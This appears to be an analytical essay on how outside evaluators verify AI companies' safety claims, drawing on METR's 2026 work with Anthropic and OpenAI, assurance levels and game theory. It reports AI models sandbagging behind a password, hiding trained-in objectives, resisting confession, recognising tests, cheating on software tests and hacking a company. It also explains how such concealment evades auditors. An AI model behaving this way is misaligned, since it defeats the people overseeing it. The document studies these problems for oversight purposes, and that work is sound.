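The summary appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model. Anthropic concludes there that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and adds that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". The statement about external testing can be true even though METR was not checking a threshold, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for verification, which METR had said it was not providing.

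A finding that is consistent with a claim may be only weak evidence for it. Suppose results like METR's had a 90% chance of appearing if Anthropic's conclusion was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. A reader who started out 50% confident in the conclusion should then become 60% confident. Short tests of a model on research tasks will always have this weakness to some degree, because they do not directly measure how much faster Anthropic's own staff work.

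In June, OpenAI had given METR more access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) could use a version without safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR had received sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Deeper access can therefore leave a verifier less free to publish what it learns.

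### Four assurance levels

An audience needs a way to tell a two-week test from a two-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise with the auditor's time and access.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off; its reasoning; limited internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
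| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, computing records, samples of training logs, safety documents; staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, any process or decision, relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
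| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company; facilities, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The requirements for auditors also get stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, a small team can do the audit if it discloses its conflicts of interest. From AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams check the company, probably with government involvement.

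Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect more work if companies followed this advice. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, but not about the descriptions of what each level can miss, where they make only modest claims for today's audits.

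At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A clean report can reassure people who worry that a developer is careless, but it does much less for people who think the developer would lie. Suppose an AAL-2 audit would catch 80% of careless breaches and 10% of deliberate ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A clean report would then raise an audience's confidence that the developer is complying from 50% to 83% if the audience fears carelessness, but only to 51% if it fears deliberate cheating.

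Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on even an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. Audiences that never accepted the verifier are likely to include such sceptics.

### Looking for planted secrets

It is hard to know how often evaluators miss something a developer or model is hiding, because successful concealment goes unnoticed. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it.

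*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. Four teams investigated a model without knowing what objective the researchers had trained into it. Three found the objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data.

This proves that people can sometimes find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but it is weak evidence about how much access helps. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team that failed would be the team with the least access. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Because no team investigated a model without a hidden objective, the experiment could not show how often such teams raise false alarms.

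The auditing game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sandbagging and innocent models. A sandbagging model conceals its true abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team of three or four people trained five models, two of which underperformed unless their input contained a secret password. The other three were benign, but the team could give them odd habits that might make them look suspicious. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

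The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three innocent models and only one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. If the first result were typical, an accusation from this team would be a reason to trust a model more, since the team accused innocent models at a higher rate than sandbaggers. But Taylor and colleagues stress that one team and ten models, including those in an easier trial game, are too few to estimate rates.

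The first team set out to deceive the second, so the game is more like auditing a malicious developer than auditing one whose model learned to sandbag by accident. Taylor and colleagues think accidental sandbagging may be easier to find, though it could be harder to find in a model that adapted to resist its investigators.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters less for an if-then commitment, because a verifier checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs its true score, whatever the reason for the earlier low one.

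*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and further training had made it less likely to confess. An AI agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

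With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58%. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, outside the usual conversation format, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read the internals did less well. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the easier models but made little difference on harder ones. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, reduced overall success to 22%. Sometimes the agent overlooked or misunderstood good evidence that a tool had produced.

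The agent's findings also depended on which evidence it used. With transcripts from a separate automated auditor, which mostly tested for sabotage in high-stakes situations, it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 60 without.

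The 58% probably overstates how well this agent would do against a host determined to deceive it. With the best tool, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours that researchers had implanted by training the model on documents describing them. When the researchers used example conversations instead, the tool was only modestly better than chat, and most of that gain vanished when they also trained the model harder not to confess. A deceptive host would choose that last combination because it is the hardest to detect. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has something to find and the agent always makes ten guesses. But a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, or a human team with more time, might do better.

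These results suggest that more access does not always raise the detection rate. Access to weights helps if the verifier is allowed to retrain the model, as Taylor and colleagues did. Permission to inspect the model's internals is less useful until there are better tools for interpreting them.

### When a clean report misleads

A skilled and honest verifier can still clear a host that has broken its promise, for example if the host shows it one version of a model and sells another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to do this if the version that does best in an evaluation is not the one customers find most useful. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of breaches in the model it tests, but half of all insincere hosts give it a harmless substitute. It then catches only 40% of breaches, and a clean report raises an audience's confidence that the host kept its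 promise from 50% to 61%, instead of to 83%.

Bucknall and colleagues propose giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so that users could check whether they have the version the evaluator tested without learning how the developer made it. The identifier needs to be tied to the model somehow, since a dishonest host could otherwise put the same one on two versions. At AAL-2, auditors would develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with that of the model on sale. They could, for example, send both models the same prompts and compare the patterns in their answers.

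The same model can also become more dangerous after the test if the developer loosens a filter or gives it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

The host might also never mention the model or training run that broke the promise, which is the completeness problem again. The proposed remedy, *compute accounting*, resembles the uranium accounts in South Africa. The auditor compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records account for. If the chips could have done 1,000 units of work in a year and the records account for 950, the remaining 50 could hide a forbidden run that needed 40 units but not one that needed 200.

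The company could also disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one, or rent chips that do not appear in its accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking random samples of logs for false entries, and protecting and rewarding employees who report hidden computing. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without good reason. They accept that compute accounting is technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust. Cryptographic and hardware checks might eventually reduce the need for trust.

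A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell evaluations from real use even when it did not say so. Reading its reasoning would then not be enough to show whether it knew. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tests more than any other publicly tested model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, but warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

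A test that looks thorough can miss bad behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a verifier puts a badly behaved model through 20 scenarios, each with a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 88%. If the model recognises nine scenarios in ten and behaves well in those, the average chance per scenario falls to 1%, and the chance over all 20 falls to 18%. A clean report would then raise an audience's confidence from 50% to only about 54%.

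One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends matching the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty to real conditions as far as is practical. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors simulate realistic traffic and continuing to monitor the model after release, when it is in ordinary use. The kind of retraining that Taylor and colleagues used can recover hidden abilities, but they tried it only on tasks with clear right answers. It is unclear whether it would help a verifier find out how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being checked.

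A promise can be too vague to break, as pledges to slow down often are, and a verifier then cannot detect a violation however much access it has. Anthropic's statement about its pace of development is more precise, but to check it, a verifier would still need to know how long an acceleration must last to count as "sustained" and how to separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra staff and computing.

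Before the check starts, the host and the verifier should publish what result they would both call a breach. If the host won't agree to one, the verifier can still report what it found, but it should not say that the host kept its promise.

### What the verifier needs to hide from the host

An AI evaluator needs to keep some of its plans from the developer, just as the OSCE observers in Armenia did not announce their routes. This is difficult if the evaluator works through the developer's own interface, because the developer may be able to record every question the evaluator asks.

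Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as one side needing information that the other wants to hide, and a *mutual privacy* problem as this happening in both directions. For example, the evaluator may want training data that the developer keeps secret, while the developer may want to see the evaluator's questions, which the evaluator must keep secret to reuse them. Bucknall and colleagues find that people designing access arrangements have concentrated on protecting developers and have rarely considered evaluators.

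If test questions get into the next model's training data, even by accident, memorised answers may inflate its score. A developer acting in bad faith could also train a model to behave well on the exact scenarios the verifier uses. Even without seeing the questions, a developer who knows the scoring method may be able to train for a good score instead of good behaviour. Evaluators have another reason to keep questions about hacking or weapons secret, since the questions themselves may be dangerous.

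Evaluators are less willing to ask some questions when the developer operates the interface. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. An evaluator that withholds its best questions protects them for later use but learns less about the model it is testing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried a similar approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Its system used protected areas of computer chips to hide each side's material from the other, but so far only for small models that no customer uses.

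If a verifier keeps its questions secret from the host, an audience that did not choose the verifier cannot judge whether the questions were hard enough, and may suspect it of asking easy ones to favor the host. The verifier could reduce that suspicion by regularly replacing its questions and publishing the old ones with the model's answers, leaving out anything that would help someone build a weapon.

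## What evaluators inside AI companies found and were allowed to publish

Evaluators keep some of their questions secret from AI companies, but the companies keep much more secret from the public, so an outsider with deep access has to agree with the company on what the outsider may publish. METR has worked under several such agreements, which gave the companies very different amounts of control over publication.

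METR's early reviews covered reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both a full draft and a redacted one, so METR knew what the public would not see. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised text before the review came out, and METR published reviews of both versions and noted the differences. If METR had reviewed only the revised text, readers might never have learned what was wrong with the original.

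### A sound conclusion with weak support

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR agreed about the risk but found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered this poor evidence, partly because the sample was small. If one in seven employees thought the model could do a researcher's job, a survey of 20 would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. METR also considered the questions coarse and poorly framed, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed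 up research dangerously before it could automate it fully.

METR said that with only the Risk Report to go on, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

The review is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about Anthropic's next risk report, because Anthropic's reasoning was too weak to rely on for a more capable model, and a new model will not have had months of public use.

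The Risk Report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this material during other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Four companies that could leave quietly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

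METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval. But OpenAI's staff still had to approve METR's later post about GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Until a company had approved its information for the report, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore could not distinguish a company that had left from one that had never joined. Suppose six companies join such a project, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave after reading their private reports. The public report then covers four companies, one with serious problems. A reader would put the rate of serious problems at 25%, although it was 50% among the companies that joined.

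METR also said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the project's design and its own judgement calls. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and mentioned them in the report only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The published report is therefore probably somewhat more favorable to the companies than METR's private opinion of them, though probably not in its main conclusions.

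### Promises of deeper access

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator that month, and METR's staff moved in during October.

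An embedded evaluator sees far more than any company would publish, so its independence depends heavily on who controls the text of its report. Under conditions METR published on 14 October, a company may have redaction rights, but METR must be free to disclose that the company used them and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. This lets the company keep its secrets without making a report look complete when important evidence is missing.

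On 15 October, Anthropic set out three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Its agreement with embedded evaluators limits redactions to narrow categories of information. At the time, METR was finishing a separate assessment of Anthropic under terms that let the company redact anything non-public. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this assessment had begun well before the embedding programme and was not part of it.

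| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could keep out of print |
| --- | --- |
| Four-company report, February to March | Any non-public information about itself, or all of it by leaving |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, June | OpenAI had to approve the whole post |
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information, though METR could publish its main conclusions |
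| Embedded staff at Anthropic, from October | Only narrow categories of information |

The heavy redactions in METR's November reports are therefore poor evidence of how the embedding agreement will work. The new terms are better as written, but they will help readers only if Anthropic interprets the redaction categories narrowly. A category as broad as "commercially sensitive" could cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

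### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, code written and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews on subjects agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that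 it considered too sensitive to share.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how well they performed. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for the project. They probably understood the subject better than anyone else at the company, but an assessment that relies on a company's staff in this way gives little protection if the company wants to mislead. There is no sign that Anthropic wanted to, and the data it handed over cast doubt on what it had told the public.

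### How METR measured the speed of progress

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as released ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

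METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise as much in a year as they previously did in about 23 months (18 to 34 months across the confidence interval).

Scores for newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also made it much less plausible that there had been one sudden jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue for that explanation. People outside the company could not have settled the question from its product launches.

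The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the difference might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

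METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is less clear whether Anthropic's models are improving as quickly at open-ended work, where success is harder to measure.

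According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the finding deserves a little more weight because it went against the team's expectations.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they could try many more ideas.

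In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

The cause matters because Anthropic's public claim in August was about how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's benchmark estimate covers progress from all causes. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

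METR said it might have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates had risen further in recent months, or if real-world effects were growing faster than benchmark scores. It might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. METR also saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

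### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published a Risk Report in August, covering events up to 15 July. In the public version, it acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

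The public sentence matches the private estimate but leaves out the uncertainty, a serious omission when the estimate is so close to the threshold of 2. For example, if the best estimate were 1.9 and the standard error 0.3, there would be a 37% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but a reader of the public version had no reason to think the estimate was close to the threshold.

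METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

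METR published a review of this Risk Report alongside its assessment. It judged there that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is weaker than a finding that Anthropic broke its own policy, which would have required METR to establish that the models had crossed the threshold and that Anthropic should have recognised this and responded differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

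Anthropic could have had outsiders examine the August report earlier. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR's review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the period the report covered. Models finish training every month or two, so a review this late can correct the record but can do little about decisions the company has already made.

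### Why most of the evidence stayed private

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence before publication. McCandlish argued that the details could help other developers go faster. This was partly a safety argument, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks METR was worried about.

This argument is reasonable, because if one training method explained much of the speedup, publishing it would help every other developer, including the less careful ones. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so readers cannot tell from them which motive mattered more.

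METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. The missing evidence was often ambiguous even to those who had seen it, and the public could not weigh it or compare it with information from other sources. METR said people would therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

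Redactions can mislead readers even when every remaining word is true. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally strong pieces of evidence, six suggesting fast progress and four suggesting slow progress, and the company removes five of the six. A reader who weighs only the five that remain will reach the opposite conclusion from the evaluator. METR's right to publish its main conclusions, and to say that they depended on redacted evidence, offers some protection against this. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the private case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one.

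Readers have to trust METR most on its view of the bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. But the benchmark estimate comes with an interval and a description of the method, which critics can question.

Outsiders could check the redactions without publishing the secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the full report, and the blogger thezvi supports the suggestion. Alternatively, a body that neither Anthropic nor METR appointed could read the full and redacted versions and say whether the redactions were necessary. It would not need to repeat the assessment, and could do much of the work in a few days.

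### Did the findings hurt Anthropic?

These findings are stronger evidence of METR's independence if Anthropic would have preferred to keep them quiet, but Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says the sale could be the biggest of its kind ever. Some investors would have been pleased that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that the whole industry was moving too quickly. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and called the work a good illustration of why outside evaluators are useful.

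It is harder to see how Anthropic gained from METR's view that the company had publicly understated the acceleration and might have crossed its own warning threshold. Investors may care whether a company's statements are accurate, and governments may ask why they had to wait for an outsider to correct one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that METR is captured. A captured evaluator might be almost as likely as an honest one to report fast progress, say 50% compared with 60%, so that report would lower the reader's estimate only to 26%. A report that the host had understated its progress would lower the estimate from 30% to 5% if a captured evaluator had a 5% chance of making it and an honest one had a 40% chance.

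Anthropic could have redacted the non-public wording of its August report, but it let METR publish the comparison. This might mean the company accepted an embarrassing finding. A suspicious reader could also say Anthropic allowed the comparison because it did not find it very embarrassing.

METR's May review may be better evidence of its independence, even though it attracted less attention. Anthropic had no obvious commercial benefit from an outsider saying that its risk report was badly argued and that it had miscounted a survey answer. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access, so METR did not lose access over this criticism, though one case is not enough to show that it never would.

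McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood against the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis would be most useful if Anthropic stated what evidence would show that it had crossed the early-warning threshold, and when it thought that had happened. A second estimate of its speed, based on data that outsiders cannot see, would not resolve much.

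### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to those who do. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate a summer incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

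Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In the post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

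Wang says OpenAI made a different complaint about her, that she had opened an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), she says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that sharing information with an evaluator was part of the complaint, but Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. OpenAI has not said what the three did.

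Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss an employee who gives away secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss the details. But employees who are told only that a colleague mishandled information cannot know which conversations are safe. In a letter published on 8 October, the three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI's leadership replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

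Whatever the reason for the dismissals, fear among employees could greatly reduce what an evaluator finds. Suppose ten employees know about a broken promise and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it in an interview. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help both sides, because employees could speak freely within the rules and the company could point to a specific breach.

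### OpenAI's November agreements

The three former employees had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements in detail.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with rules on using what staff say |
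| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | A narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may give these evaluators source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, as each job requires. Most outsiders get much less access. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and has provisionally agreed to a second assessment covering OpenAI's monitoring.

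But thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise in September. The evaluators are there for short pilots, cannot read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. The agreements let them evaluate OpenAI's models and tests, but none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a claim thezvi finds plausible. It did not mention Altman's pledge to give outside auditors access like an employee's. All three former employees see this as a retreat. Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and none of his colleagues could explain why they needed to after Altman's pledge. These are first agreements, and OpenAI could still widen them. Transluce, for instance,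 is due to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with deeper access.

Apollo's publication terms are stronger in some ways than METR's were for its November assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

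The terms are stricter about interviews. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious employees, but also lets it withhold testimony that only insiders could provide. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers could take the refusal as only weak evidence against OpenAI, because the company would have a reason to refuse if the statement were false as well as if it were true but embarrassing.

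## What rivals and foreign governments can check for themselves

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work on terms they negotiated with AI companies. A rival developer or a foreign government took no part in those negotiations, did not choose the evaluators and cannot read the evidence the companies withheld. It may prefer to rely on what it can check itself.

### How sure a rival has to be

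Suppose a rival developer has to choose between slowing down and racing. It gets 4 if both developers slow down, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. If q is the probability that the other developer slows down, the rival can expect 4q from slowing down and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing. Slowing down is better only if q is above two-thirds.

A rival that starts out 50% confident therefore slows down after a clean report from the usual verifier, which raises its confidence to 83%. A clean report from the weaker verifier, which detects only 30% of breaches, raises its confidence to 58%, so the rival still races. If a rival starts out less than about 30% confident, even a clean report from the usual verifier doesn't change its decision.

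If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other developer does, so verifying the other's restraint can't change a single, final decision. It may change their decisions if they can reconsider. Suppose they choose every quarter for two years, and each goes back to racing once it catches the other cheating. Mutual restraint is worth 32 to each of them over the eight quarters. A cheat gets 5 a quarter until the other developer catches it and 2 a quarter afterwards, so cheating is better only if it stays hidden for at least six quarters. Verification can work this way only if the checks cover both developers and a lead of a few months isn't enough to win the race outright.

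In June 2026 Anthropic said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. That fits a developer that gets 3 from racing while others slow down, since it would get 4 by joining them, but one that gets 5 from racing could say the same to encourage others to slow down. If every developer waits for verified restraint from the others, they will all keep racing and get 2 each instead of 4. To avoid this, they would need to start slowing down together, with the checks already in place.

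### When access reveals too much

A rival could settle its doubts by sending its own inspectors, but the host has reason to keep them out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one of which could secretly build weapons while the other tries to prevent this. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also expose other secrets, such as how well the host defends its bases. An agreement therefore needs inspections that detect cheating reliably enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much that the inspectors' government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

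Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first requirement is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build weapons succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the host for complying, G is how much better off the host would be with the weapons than if it were caught, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the host's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

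With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the expected gain is 5, so τ has to be at least 0.44. Suppose the inspecting side would exploit what it learned once its access was deep enough to push τ above 0.6. Any level of access that puts τ between 0.44 and 0.6 would then support an agreement. If the limit were 0.3, no level of access would support one, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement.

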